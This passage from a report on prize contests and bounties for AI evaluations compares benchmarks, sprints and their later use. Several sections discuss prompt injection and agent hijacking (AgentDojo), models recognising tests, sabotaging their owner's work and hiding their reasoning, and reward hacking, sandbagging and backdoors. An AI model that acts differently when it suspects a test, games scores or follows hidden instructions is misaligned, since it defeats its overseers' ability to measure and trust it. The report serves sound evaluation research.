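| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after seeing many with the same answer | Rises throughout |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Falls |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that helps to answer a question | Falls |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | Falls |
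| Prompt Injection | Follow an order to ignore later instructions | Falls |

Accounts of the contest differ on whether six or seven of the eleven trends reversed. Wei and colleagues count the six U-shaped tasks. McKenzie and colleagues count seven tasks on which PaLM's performance started to improve, because they include Repetitive Algebra, on which larger PaLM models did better throughout. In both accounts, larger models still did worse on four tasks.

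Models whose scores turned upward had not necessarily solved the task. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger PaLM models still scored lower than the small ones. On Hindsight Neglect, by contrast, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4, although GPT-4 still did poorly on Memo Trap.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier task that distracts the model. In Sig Figs, the easier task is rounding to decimal places. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier task and get the real question wrong, while large models do what the question asks. The researchers call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it.

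The prompt also affects the result. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, performance on the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling on PaLM became U-shaped or flat as models grew. When the example also included the reasoning, models of every size answered almost every Modus Tollens question correctly. A sponsor who tries only one prompt may wrongly conclude that models cannot do something, which would be dangerous in a test of hacking or weapons skills.

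The Prompt Injection task shows the opposite problem. A prompt injection attack hides instructions in text that a model processes, such as an email. Performance on the task improved with model size at first and then got worse, so an organiser who ran it only on small models would have seen no sign of danger. McKenzie and colleagues thought this weakness was the most likely to persist in bigger models, unless developers found a way to separate instructions from other text.

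### How Humanity's Last Exam filtered questions

Humanity's Last Exam first tested each submitted question on several leading models and kept it only if they failed. If the question required an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing.

About 13,000 questions remained from more than 70,000 attempts, and 2,500 of them reached the public set after two rounds of review. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, reviewers with graduate degrees chose questions in their own fields and scored them against a rubric. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers approved the best questions.

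Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the accepted questions, 41% of which are mathematical. Each question came with a detailed solution. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) credits 63 people as auditors, and the organisers asked the public to report errors after publishing the benchmark. Few contests have put as much effort into checking entries, yet many faulty questions survived, partly because of the filter itself.

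### Why hard questions are often wrong questions

Models can fail a question because it is hard or because its answer key is wrong, so a filter that keeps only the questions models fail can raise the share with wrong keys. Suppose contributors draft 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. Models answer 90% of the other 950 correctly and never give the answer listed in a wrong key. The filter removes 855 sound questions and keeps 95, along with all 50 that have wrong keys. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 34%.

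More generally, if a share w of drafts have wrong keys and models solve a share a of the sound ones, the share of survivors with wrong keys is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a)).

The problem gets worse as models improve.

| Sound questions that models solve | Questions that survive out of 1,000 | Survivors with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

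If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong keys in the 90% case, 10 questions with wrong keys remain beside 95 sound ones, and the error rate falls from about a third to about 10%. Reviewing all the drafts before the filter would give the same result, but reviewers would have to check 1,000 questions instead of 145. It therefore makes sense to run the models first, as Humanity's Last Exam did, provided that reviewers know how many errors to expect. If they assume that one key in twenty is wrong when the true figure is one in three, they will probably check too casually.

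Reviewers can also use the models' answers to decide which questions to check. In the same example, models would find the true answer to about 45 of the 50 questions with wrong keys, so several models would agree with each other and disagree with the key. If they also agreed on a wrong answer to a tenth of the 95 sound questions, the organisers would flag about 55 questions, of which 83% would have wrong keys. Under 6% of the unflagged questions would have wrong keys.

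Experts should check the flagged questions before anyone throws them out. A sound question that misleads every model in the same way may be one of the best in the contest, because it could reveal a misconception that all the models learned from their training data. A winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize has much the same statistics as a set of questions with wrong answer keys.

The calculation gives a rough idea of how many wrong answer keys reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam faced. If each of the 70,000 attempts had been a separate question and 5% had wrong keys, about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that the models failed, or 27%, would have had wrong keys before review. The true rate is unknown, partly because authors could submit several versions of one question. This may increase the error rate, since an author who rewrites a question until the models fail can make it ambiguous instead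 of harder.

### Auditing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 public questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and solution, and several leading models made eight attempts at each question. Staff at Alibaba then weighed the evidence. If a question seemed fixable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and other experts chose between them or combined them.

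| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then approved | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The auditors revised questions for unclear wording, missing assumptions and notation errors as well as for wrong answers. They left a question as uncertain if it needed expertise they lacked or if experts could not agree. These figures therefore do not mean that 73% of the answers were wrong.

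The change in models' scores better indicates how many questions had serious faults. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the verified version. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If both overall scores cover the same questions and those corrections account for the whole gain, 18% to 33% of the questions had a serious fault.

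Others judge Alibaba's models by this exam, so Alibaba has an interest in finding that the exam underrates them. The auditors also used models' answers as evidence, which may have biased some corrections towards models' usual answers. Still, their result agrees with the filter calculation, and they cite earlier independent audits that also reported wrong answers and ambiguous questions.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how such errors arise in other benchmarks. The most common cause is an automatic grading rule that rewards following the letter of an instruction over its purpose. Other errors come from older datasets reused without checking, and some questions have no single best answer. Entrants who build on a published dataset should therefore have people check a fresh sample, even if researchers have used it for years.

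Wrong keys also affect how overconfident models appear. When models first took the exam, they were often sure of answers that the key marked as wrong, and the organisers concluded that the models failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge. GPT-4o, for example, was clearly overconfident: it scored 2.7%, with a calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 89%. But if a stronger model is sure of a correct answer and the key is wrong, that also counts as overconfidence. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or the key.

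### How long the headroom lasted

When the exam was released in early 2025, DeepSeek R1 had the highest score, 8.5% on the text-only questions. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) put the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38% in February 2026. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, reported in November that Claude Opus 4.7 led models working without tools such as web search, with 46.9%. Several stronger models have come out since Opus 4.7, so the record is probably higher.

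Some of the early headroom was illusory, as it would be with any filter that keeps only questions the models fail. Suppose three models each have a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on any attempt. All three will fail it 34% of the time, and it will then enter the benchmark with no correct answers recorded. If the organisers run the same models again, each still has a 30% chance of answering it correctly, so scores can rise without any model improving. Humanity's Last Exam acknowledged that the low scores were partly a product of its filter, and warned against reading small changes near zero as progress.

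Errors in the answer key leave less room for scores to improve. If a quarter of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 75%, so a score of 46.9% is already 63% of that maximum. A model that scored 90% would have to match many of the wrong answers, which would be a strong sign that it had memorised the key.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) selects easy questions that models sometimes get wrong. The organisers took their first ideas from failures that people had posted on social media and then wrote new questions. A question qualified only if at least one of five models made a mistake in four attempts. It also had to be simple to explain and easy for people to answer, and a failure on it had to look absurd. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs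 at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

Five models with four attempts each have 20 chances to make a mistake, so a question that every model answers correctly 97% of the time has a 46% chance of passing the filter. This suits the exam, which is meant to measure how reliably models do things they can already do. Wrong answer keys are also less of a problem than in Humanity's Last Exam, because anyone can check the answers by looking at the picture.

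The organisers wrote 321 such questions and published a benchmark of 136 families, each with four variants of a question. The main score counts a family only if the model solves all four variants on repeated attempts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly but averaged 85.8% on the main score. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Google's own models did not lead, which is mildly reassuring because a company could tune a test to favour its products, as Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

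Repeated runs also show whether mistakes are random. If the family score requires four correct attempts at each of four variants, a model that erred at random on 3% of attempts would pass only 61% of families. The best models pass far more than that, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models tested, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

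The five models the organisers used as a filter were current in May and June 2026. By the launch in November, the best model was less than 8 points short of the maximum family score. The accompanying contest is meant to supply harder questions, and the organisers expect winning entries to shape later versions of the exam. Rojas reports that the $50,000 in prizes is Kaggle merchandise rather than cash. The contest closes on 15 December 2026, so it has no results yet.

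Miscounting mugs is harmless, though the same weakness could be serious in a model that reads medical scans. Requiring failures to look absurd favours questions that people will share online, but a dangerous failure may look ordinary.

### What the scores leave open

An entry can pass all four checks without measuring what its designer intended. In Pattern Match Suppression, a model must alternate between two symbols but end "unexpectedly". After A, B, A, B, A, the correct answer in the key is A. Crowd workers agreed with the key on every example they checked, and nearly all the larger models got it wrong. Yet McKenzie and colleagues concede that the instruction does not specify what counts as unexpected. A model that answers B may be unable to break a pattern, or it may have misunderstood a vague request. A tester could find out which by stating the rule explicitly and seeing whether the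 failures stop.

The same gap exists between a test and the ability it is meant to measure. "Humanity's Last Exam" says that a high score would show expert performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own. If every model's score on an entry rises steadily with its general ability, organisers learn that the entry is hard. To learn whether it measures hacking skill, for example, they need to compare scores with something outside the test, such as success at breaking into realistic systems.

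Running an entry on models also gives little evidence of how long it will stay useful. Organisers can only measure headroom on the models they have, and both the Inverse Scaling Prize and Humanity's Last Exam show how quickly scores can change. The best available check is to run an entry on several generations of models and see how fast scores have been rising. If they rose from 10% to 30% to 60% over the last three generations, the entry may stop being useful within a year. This check would have misled an organiser about Hindsight Neglect, where scores fell from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 before GPT-4 reached 100%.

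### Models that recognise tests

People who run an alignment evaluation assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. In 2023, McKenzie and colleagues could still describe the failure of this assumption as a future risk. They thought larger models might learn to tell when people were evaluating or monitoring them, but noted that nobody had yet seen this lead to deception, probably because models at the time lacked this ability.

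Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in those cases is therefore weak evidence of how the model would act without that suspicion, although the figure does not show that the suspicion made it behave better.

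The error could be large. Suppose a model sabotages its owner's work in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will measure a sabotage rate of 0.4%, 25 times too low. In 100 runs, they would have a 67% chance of seeing no sabotage.

Looking only at the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion would leave about 40 of 1,000, and even those would be hard to trust. The institute also found that models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to, so a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. The remaining runs may also differ from the others in other ways, such as being simpler or shorter.

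Contest organisers could measure how easily a model recognises each entry as a test. They would run all the alignment entries on the same model and record how often its reasoning mentions a possible test. They would also need the rate for ordinary work, since the model's reasoning may mention a possible test there too. If the rate is 5% on real tasks, 60% on one entry and 96% on another, neither entry is convincing, but the one with 60% is a better candidate for further development.

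Measuring how often models recognise an entry as a test would give entrants a reason to make their tests realistic, which few contests have rewarded directly. Organisers should also measure recognition on a model withheld from entrants. Otherwise an entrant could reword a scenario until one particular model stopped mentioning tests, without making the scenario more realistic.

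## From contest entry to an evaluation in use

An entry can win a prize and pass every check on models but still be code that only its makers can run. Somebody has to finish it, and a tester has to decide to use it. Sponsors should spend their money on attracting and judging entries if most of an evaluation's final value comes from the original idea, and more on engineers if most of it comes from later work.

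### How much the raw idea is worth

*The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2014) used the 160 Quirky products to test two opposing views. One is that a product built on a poor idea will fail, however well it is developed. The other, which the paper calls the Midas hypothesis, is that a skilled innovator with enough resources can make almost any idea valuable.

Ideas that consumers rated one standard deviation higher sold about 51% more, according to the American Marketing Association, and the link was stronger for products that had been on sale longer. At that rate, an idea rated two standard deviations higher would sell about 2.3 times as much. Experts' ratings predicted sales revenue fairly well but predicted units sold poorly.

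An effect of this size can still leave most of the variation in sales unexplained. If a product one standard deviation above the typical one sells three times as much, the ratings of the raw ideas would account for about 14% of the variation in sales, measured on a logarithmic scale. Design, price, marketing, luck and errors in the ratings would account for the other 86%.

Kornish and Ulrich also found that the quality of a raw idea predicted consumers' desire for the finished design more accurately than that desire predicted sales. This suggests that good ideas mostly led to good designs, and that much of the uncertainty came later, in the market. For an evaluation, the equivalent uncertainty is whether anyone adopts it.

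The figures may not apply to evaluations. Quirky had selected these products from more than 100 submissions a week, so the study compared good ideas with better ones, and poor ideas may do much worse. But Quirky took all its products through a similar process, while contest teams finish their own entries with very different amounts of skill, time and money. Later work therefore probably explains more of the difference between evaluations than between Quirky's products.

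The 51% figure still allows a rough comparison between buying more entries and paying for development. With perfect judges, the best of 100 entries is 0.26 standard deviations better than the best of 50, and so worth about 11% more. With a screening accuracy of 0.5, the gain is about 5%. If the sponsor instead hires an engineer who raises the winning entry's chance of being finished from 40% to 60%, the expected value rises by half. Ideas still matter, since the best of 100 would be worth 2.8 times as much as an average entry, but a contest that already has 50 entries may gain more from an engineer than from another 50 entries.

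### What happens after a hackathon

Most hackathon projects stop within days. In *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020) followed 592 projects from 73 hackathons held in April and May 2018 by looking for commits, which are saved changes to a project's code.

| Time since the event | Projects still showing commits |
|---|---|
| Any time after the end | 35.3% |
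| Day 6 | 17.1% |
| 5 months | 3.55% |

The last figure is about 21 projects, although the paper's introduction gives the share as about 5%. More than half of the teams had written that they planned to continue.

Commits are an imperfect measure of success. A finished tool may need no changes, a team may move its code elsewhere, and a single commit may only fix a typo. But for an evaluation made in a weekend, five months without a commit usually means that nobody has done the work described below.

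Winning one of a few prizes at a large event was associated with project activity in the first week, but other factors predicted activity months later. Projects lasted longer when team members had varied skills, when those skills matched the technologies they were using, and when the team planned to find users or funding. Such skill matches were rare, with the average participant listing only a quarter of the technologies their project needed. Projects with a burst of work right after the event were less likely to last.

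These are correlations, and teams with better projects may be more likely to look for users. Still, the correlations give a sponsor a reason to hold back part of a prize until the team delivers a version that an outsider can run.

Other hackathon data show a similar pattern. *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) describes a study of 11,889 American student projects in which about 85% of commits came within the first month. In *HackRep*, Halmans, Paganini and colleagues (2026) started with a much broader collection of hackathon code and discarded 73,244 of 173,600 repositories because they had no commits or no README, the file that explains what a project does and how to run it. An evaluation left in that state would give a tester very little to work with.

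A project can continue without its original team if another group wants it. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) reports on five teams in which about 70% of members meant to continue, but none did. Two projects did have a future, but with other groups that already had or were planning something similar. One participant estimated that a project needed another month to be really usable.

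Parts of a project can also be reused. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code*, a study of 22,183 projects, found that about a third of the code written during hackathons turned up in other projects. A weak evaluation might therefore still provide a good simulated office or scoring script. Sprint organisers can make both kinds of reuse more likely by inviting people who test models for a living to the final presentations, and by asking teams whether others may take over their work.

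### The work that remains

The extra month goes on repairing tasks, measuring how well people do, checking the scoring and keeping everything running. METR expects contributors to think about much of this before they write any code, and its *Specification* suggests that they describe the environment, the instructions to the model, the steps of a solution, the likely bottlenecks, the time a person would need and the way to score the result. Even so, METR's *Documentation* describes quality assurance as the main difficulty in assessing tasks.

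Repairing an entry usually starts with a person attempting the task with exactly the instructions and tools the model will get. If the task is to fix a web server, the tester may find that the instructions leave out a password, that the server sometimes fails to start, or that the scoring script accepts only one of two correct fixes. Each of these problems would make a model look less capable than it is.

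Human baselines show how hard a task is, but they take many hours of work. Having three people attempt each of 30 eight-hour tasks takes 720 hours. The baselines are also imprecise. If skilled people's times on a task typically differ by a factor of two, three attempts estimate the typical time only to within a factor of about 2.2 in either direction, at the 95% confidence level. Ten attempts narrow this to about 1.5. For HCAST, a set of 189 tasks that METR published in 2025, people spent more than 1,500 hours on 563 attempts. That is about three attempts per task, so the average over many tasks is much more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

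Scoring needs checks against cheating as well as mistakes. eddyariki (2026), in *Research Paper Summaries*, describes BenchJack, a system by Hao Wang and colleagues that uses coding agents to look for flaws in benchmarks. Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. They say frontier models do this spontaneously. They compiled eight recurring flaws from past incidents into a checklist for benchmark designers.

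Even a few loopholes can distort a result. Suppose a model can solve 20% of a set of 40 tasks without using loopholes. If four of the tasks have a loophole that the model always finds, its score rises to 28%. A tester might mistake that for a real gain over an older model that hadn't found the loopholes.

Hiding the scoring tests from the model removes some of these opportunities. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted changes that people had already made to real software projects, and METR scored its code with tests that those people had written and the model couldn't see. Although the tasks and tests already existed, METR's staff spent a few hours revising the model's instructions, partly so that it would submit its work properly. A winning contest entry with newly written tests will probably need more work than that.

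An evaluation needs maintenance for as long as people use it. Tasks can break when a software package changes or a download disappears. If each of 40 tasks has a 10% chance of breaking in a year, there is only a 1.5% chance that all of them still work after one year, and about 11 will have broken after three. A prize paid once gives nobody a reason to fix them, so a sponsor who wants a lasting evaluation has to name a maintainer and pay them.

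### METR's task bounty

Through a bounty announced on 16 December 2023, METR bought finished tasks for its own tests. At first, it wanted tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, ideally including some that would take more than 20.

By March 2024, METR had replaced this call with a full guide for contributors. That month, Apart Research ran a weekend sprint for the bounty, where METR staff held office hours and participants could share a prize with whoever tested their task. JaimeRV (2025) reports in *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* that Apart's work with METR led to hundreds of tasks. But creating a task didn't guarantee that METR would buy it.

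Under the later terms, METR paid at least $300 for each hour that it estimated a professional would need, with a bonus of up to 50% for tasks that were unusual, relevant to threats and easy to run. The rate rewarded long tasks, so METR added rules against padding:

- Time spent waiting for a computer did not count.
- Repeated steps could earn less after the first time.
- Steps without evidence of testing could also earn less.

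A ten-hour task might include two hours of waiting for a model to train and three hours of repeating earlier steps. If METR paid half the normal rate for the repeated steps, the task would earn $1,950 instead of $3,000. An entrant could therefore earn more by testing a task thoroughly than by making it longer. METR also offered to acknowledge contributors publicly and told them that a good submission might speed up a job application.

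METR paid out more than $100,000. At the basic rate, $100,000 buys about 333 hours of tasks, or 33 ten-hour tasks. METR may have bought more tasks than that, because the total was above $100,000 and some tasks were short, or fewer, because some of the money went to bonuses and specifications.

The bounty closed to new entries on 18 November 2024, according to the *Introduction* to METR's guide. METR's *Pausing the Bounty* told earlier entrants to expect an email about whether their submission would go forward. Anyone could still suggest ideas for tasks, but METR would choose who built them and was hiring people to do so under contract. The notice gives no reason for the change, so the closure is not evidence that the bounty had failed.

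The notice also omits the numbers of accepted and rejected entries, which are very important for judging the bounty. Suppose METR's staff spent three hours reviewing each entry. Each accepted task would then have taken six hours of review if they accepted half the entries, or 30 hours if they accepted one in ten. At $100 an hour, 30 hours of review would cost as much as the bounty on a ten-hour task.

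In 2024, METR ran GPT-4o on 77 tasks from its collection. The tasks came from 30 families, each a group of variations on one task. They covered software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning, research and reasoning, and took people from a few minutes to several hours. Bounty contributions also went into HCAST, a set of 189 tasks that METR has used to estimate the length of tasks AI models can complete. It is unknown how many of the 189 began as bounty entries.

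The UK AI Security Institute also ran its late-2024 bounty to buy tests for its own use, so an accepted evaluation already had a likely user, unlike a prizewinner that still has to find one. It paid entrants mainly for building designs that had already passed review, and the building stage is where hackathon projects are usually abandoned. The numbers of designs, accepted evaluations and later uses are unknown, so the bounty supports this approach in principle but doesn't show that it works in practice.

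### What safety sprints have produced

Records of safety sprints cover the entries better than their later use. In an early language-model sprint in 2022, 15 participants submitted seven projects in 44 hours. One team added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for Hindsight Neglect, a winning task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, and accuracy rose from 35% to 81%. The team had shown that part of the failure depended on how the tester asked the question, though it hadn't built a new evaluation.

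Another team at the same sprint wrote 123 requests for harmful advice and judged 115 of the model's answers dangerous. OpenAI's filter flagged only 22 of the 123. The team did not choose its requests systematically, so these numbers do not measure how often the filter would fail in general. A usable evaluation would need a defined set of requests, independent raters and some harmless requests to check for false alarms.

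Apart Research reports that 34 people submitted 11 projects at a later sprint on AI testing. One team looked for tasks on which larger models do worse, testing models on counting letters, chaining premises and solving equations. It found an incidental decline on one task and a U-shaped trend on another. A weekend is enough to rule out a poor idea like this, which can save someone else months of work.

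Counts of entries can also overstate how much safety work a contest produces. Yixiong, a co-director of Georgia Tech's AI safety student group, described a safety track at the university's main AI hackathon, which had about 350 participants and 104 projects. Sixteen teams, or about 50 people, entered the safety track, and Yixiong judged six of their projects solid or relevant. Teams could enter as many tracks as they liked, so many of the other ten projects were probably general ones that were also entered in the safety track.

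Most of the six teams were new to AI safety. Yixiong, an organiser, most liked a project that placed a model in a realistic setting with sensitive information and tested it against several kinds of attack. Other projects had agents play cooperative games or compared how well models and people spotted reasoning that did not reflect how an answer was reached. Yixiong guessed that a stronger presence at the venue could have doubled the number of solid projects. Organisers could easily test this at the next event with a staffed table and a worked example.

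Expert help during a contest weekend may matter more than the number of participants. Apart's sprint for the Global South drew 216 submissions, of which 13 won or received an honourable mention. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports that one site in Bogotá produced 11 of the submissions and four of the 13 recognised entries. The success rate was 36% at that site and about 4% elsewhere. The organiser believed this was the only site with expert mentors available all weekend.

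This evidence does not show that mentoring alone explains the site's results. The site had 179 applicants and 33 people on the first day, so its participants may have been unusually able or committed, and a difference of a few winners can arise by luck. According to the organiser, participants wanted to continue afterwards, but the organiser had a full-time job and could offer only evenings and weekends. Mentoring four teams part-time for several months might have produced more than running another weekend for forty teams.

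Apart has built a longer route for this reason. After a 48-hour sprint, promising participants can spend four to six weeks in its Studio and then four to six months in its Fellowship. JaimeRV counted 485 sprint reports, 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed publications by November 2025. If every publication had begun as a sprint report, 4.5% of reports would have led to one. The true rate may be lower, because fellows could have started papers in other ways. It could still rise, because recent reports have had little time to become papers. Many of the reports and papers are not evaluations.

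Some sprints offer a smaller next step. Apart's January 2026 sprint on AI manipulation drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects, according to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues. The organisers invited the top teams to present posters at a workshop the following month. A team can get advice or find a collaborator at a poster session, but it still has to do the engineering.

### How DarkBench grew out of a sprint

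The best-documented success from Apart's sprints is DarkBench, an alignment evaluation that tests whether chatbots manipulate users through "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *DarkBench* that the work originated in Apart's sprints, and they thank the Long-Term Future Fund for paying for it.

Turning the weekend prototype into a finished evaluation took a lot more work. The team tried nine patterns and kept six, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and changing the meaning of a text while summarising it. They defined each pattern, wrote example prompts by hand, used language models to generate more, and reviewed and reworded the results. This produced 660 prompts.

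The researchers put every prompt to 14 models, which gave 9,240 conversations. Three of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, each judged every conversation, making 27,720 judgements, and human experts reviewed samples. In 48% of conversations on average, the judges found the pattern that the prompt was meant to provoke. The rate ranged from 13% for flattery to 79% for changes of meaning.

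Using three judges revealed that the Gemini judge rated Gemini models more leniently than the other two did when checking for favouritism towards a company's own products. A weekend team with a single automatic judge could have published a biased ranking without noticing. The prompts were written to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48% is not an estimate of how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use.

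ICLR selected DarkBench for an oral presentation, which JaimeRV says 1.8% of accepted papers received. JaimeRV also says the paper led to its first author, Esben Kran, being invited to advise the EU AI Office on evaluating manipulation. The invitation is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the office ran DarkBench.

DarkBench is good evidence that a sprint idea can become a serious evaluation if people keep working on it. But Kran was also the head of Apart at the time, so it is weak evidence that an open call finds talent its organisers would have missed. Sami Jawhar, another lead contributor, is a better example of that, having joined METR largely because of an Apart hackathon project, according to JaimeRV. Sponsors should still count new employees separately from new evaluations.

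JaimeRV's appeal for donations names two other pieces of work that reached developers or governments. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have used a method for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Another team presented a critique of Meta's cybersecurity evaluations to Meta's staff. Both could make existing evaluations more trustworthy, but neither is a new evaluation in the usual sense, so a contest that accepts only new tests would exclude them.

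### SafeBench and work that was already under way

SafeBench has a much better record of later use than any sprint. According to the Center for AI Safety, judges assessed entries on how clearly they measured safety, how beneficial progress on them would be and how easy they were to score. The $250,000 in prizes went to eight benchmarks, all with public papers, code and data.

It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the contest, because the Center for AI Safety accepted any benchmark released after 25 March 2024, the day the contest opened. In the table, "unknown" means there is no clear evidence either way.

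| Winner | What it tests | Sign that it did not depend on the contest | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking, with 40 challenges | A grant programme from 2023 funded it | US and UK government institutes, Anthropic, xAI |
| AgentDojo | Whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, with 97 tasks | Its makers presented it at a conference before entries closed | US government institute, xAI |
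| BackdoorLLM | Attacks that plant hidden triggers in a model | Unknown | Unknown |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting 40 serious flaws from real web applications | Unknown | OpenAI |
| JailBreakV | Jailbreaks of models that accept images | Its paper appeared within two weeks of the contest's opening | Unknown |
| Poser | Detecting deceptive models from their internal workings, with 324 pairs | Unknown | Unknown |
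| Situational Awareness Dataset | What a model knows about itself, with over 13,000 questions | Its makers presented it at a conference before entries closed | Unknown |
| BioLP-bench | Finding errors in biological laboratory instructions | Unknown | xAI |

AI developers or governments have used at least four of the eight winners, a high rate of adoption for a research prize. xAI reported results on three of them when it released Grok 4 in 2025, and OpenAI has used CVE-Bench to assess the hacking ability of its coding models.

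The two most widely used winners were already in use before they won. Governments and Anthropic had already used Cybench when the Center for AI Safety announced the award. Invariant Labs reports in *AgentDojo wins competition* that AgentDojo's makers had released it the year before and presented it at NeurIPS 2024, where it attracted a lot of interest. The prizes may have brought these benchmarks more users or rewarded their teams for maintaining them, but they did not lead to the benchmarks' creation or first use.

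JailBreakV is an even clearer case. A team is unlikely to have designed, built and written up a benchmark of 28,000 test cases in less than two weeks, so most of the work probably came before the contest. For the other winners, publication dates alone don't show whether the work began before the contest. A team that published in August 2024 could have started because of the prize, or a year earlier. The organisers could have asked each entrant, before judging, when the work began and who had paid for it.

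AgentDojo also shows how much an evaluation can change after publication. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute reported that its staff had fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added more harmful scenarios, such as stealing a database. New attacks developed for the exercise raised the rate at which an agent followed hidden instructions from 11% to 81%. A tester using only the published attacks would have concluded that the agent was fairly safe. The original benchmark made this work possible, but the institute's staff had to do it before the results were useful for judging risk.

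### What became of BIG-bench

BIG-bench is an older example of large-scale open collection. In 2021, a group led by Google researchers invited anyone to submit tasks for language models through GitHub, with co-authorship as the reward. The collection released in 2022 had 204 tasks from about 450 authors at 132 institutions. The tasks ranged from logic puzzles and chess to guessing a film from a string of emoji.

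Later that year, another Google-led team selected 23 tasks, about 11% of the original collection, on which models had not yet beaten the average human rater. This subset, BIG-Bench Hard, became a standard test, and developers reported results on it for many of their models. The team excluded some of the other tasks because models had already passed human raters on them. It excluded others because they had too few examples or no human baseline, so a task with a sound idea could be left out because nobody had finished developing it.

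By 2025, leading models were close to the maximum score even on BIG-Bench Hard, and Google DeepMind replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one that tested a similar ability. The ideas behind the tasks stayed useful for longer than the test items did. Sponsors therefore have a reason to record what each task is meant to measure and how its makers produced the items, so that others can build the next version without starting again.

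### Entries, winners and later use

The final table counts an evaluation as used if a developer, a specialist evaluator or a government is known to have run it or its method on a model. Citations and invitations do not count. A number marked "unknown" may be above zero, since companies and governments can use a test without announcing it. The rows are not directly comparable, because an entry can be a single question, a weekend report or a finished benchmark.

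SafeBench's four known successes are about 4% of its entries and half of its winners. For most of the other contests, nobody has published enough to calculate either rate. Organisers could fill many of these gaps by writing to every winner and a sample of losers a year after the results.

| Contest or programme | Entries | Winners or accepted entries | Known later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | 8 | At least 4 |
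| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | 11 | All 11 in research at Google; use in safety decisions unknown |
| METR task bounty | Unknown | Unknown | Some by METR; number unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute bounty | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| BIG-bench | Unknown | 204 tasks | 23 tasks as BIG-Bench Hard |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Over 70,000 attempts | 2,500 public questions | The whole set, by several developers |
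| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contest | More than 600 | 10 | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind and Kaggle's 2026 contest on cognitive abilities | Unknown | 14 prizes | Unknown |
| Early language-model sprint, 2022 | 7 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Georgia Tech safety track | 16, of 104 at the whole event | 6 judged solid or relevant | Unknown |
| Apart's AI manipulation sprint, 2026 | 70 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apart's Global South sprint | 216 | 13, including honourable mentions | Unknown |
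| All Apart sprints to November 2025 | 485 reports | 22 papers, not all necessarily from sprints | At least 1 method, by Anthropic and the UK institute |

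## What contests cost compared with other ways to get evaluations

A contest requires prize money, organisers' and judges' time, computing, and unpaid work from entrants. Four evaluations in use would be an excellent return if the $250,000 of prize money were all that SafeBench required. Sponsors pay for little of the entrants' work, so a contest can be cheap for its sponsor even when the total resources used are very large.

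### Who pays for 600 entries

Suppose a contest with $500,000 in prizes attracts 600 entries, and each takes 40 hours to make. Three judges each spend half an hour on every entry, or 900 hours in all, and the organisers work another 600 hours. The sponsor also supplies $50,000 of computing. The table values everyone's time at $100 an hour.

| Cost | To the sponsor | To everyone |
|---|---|---|
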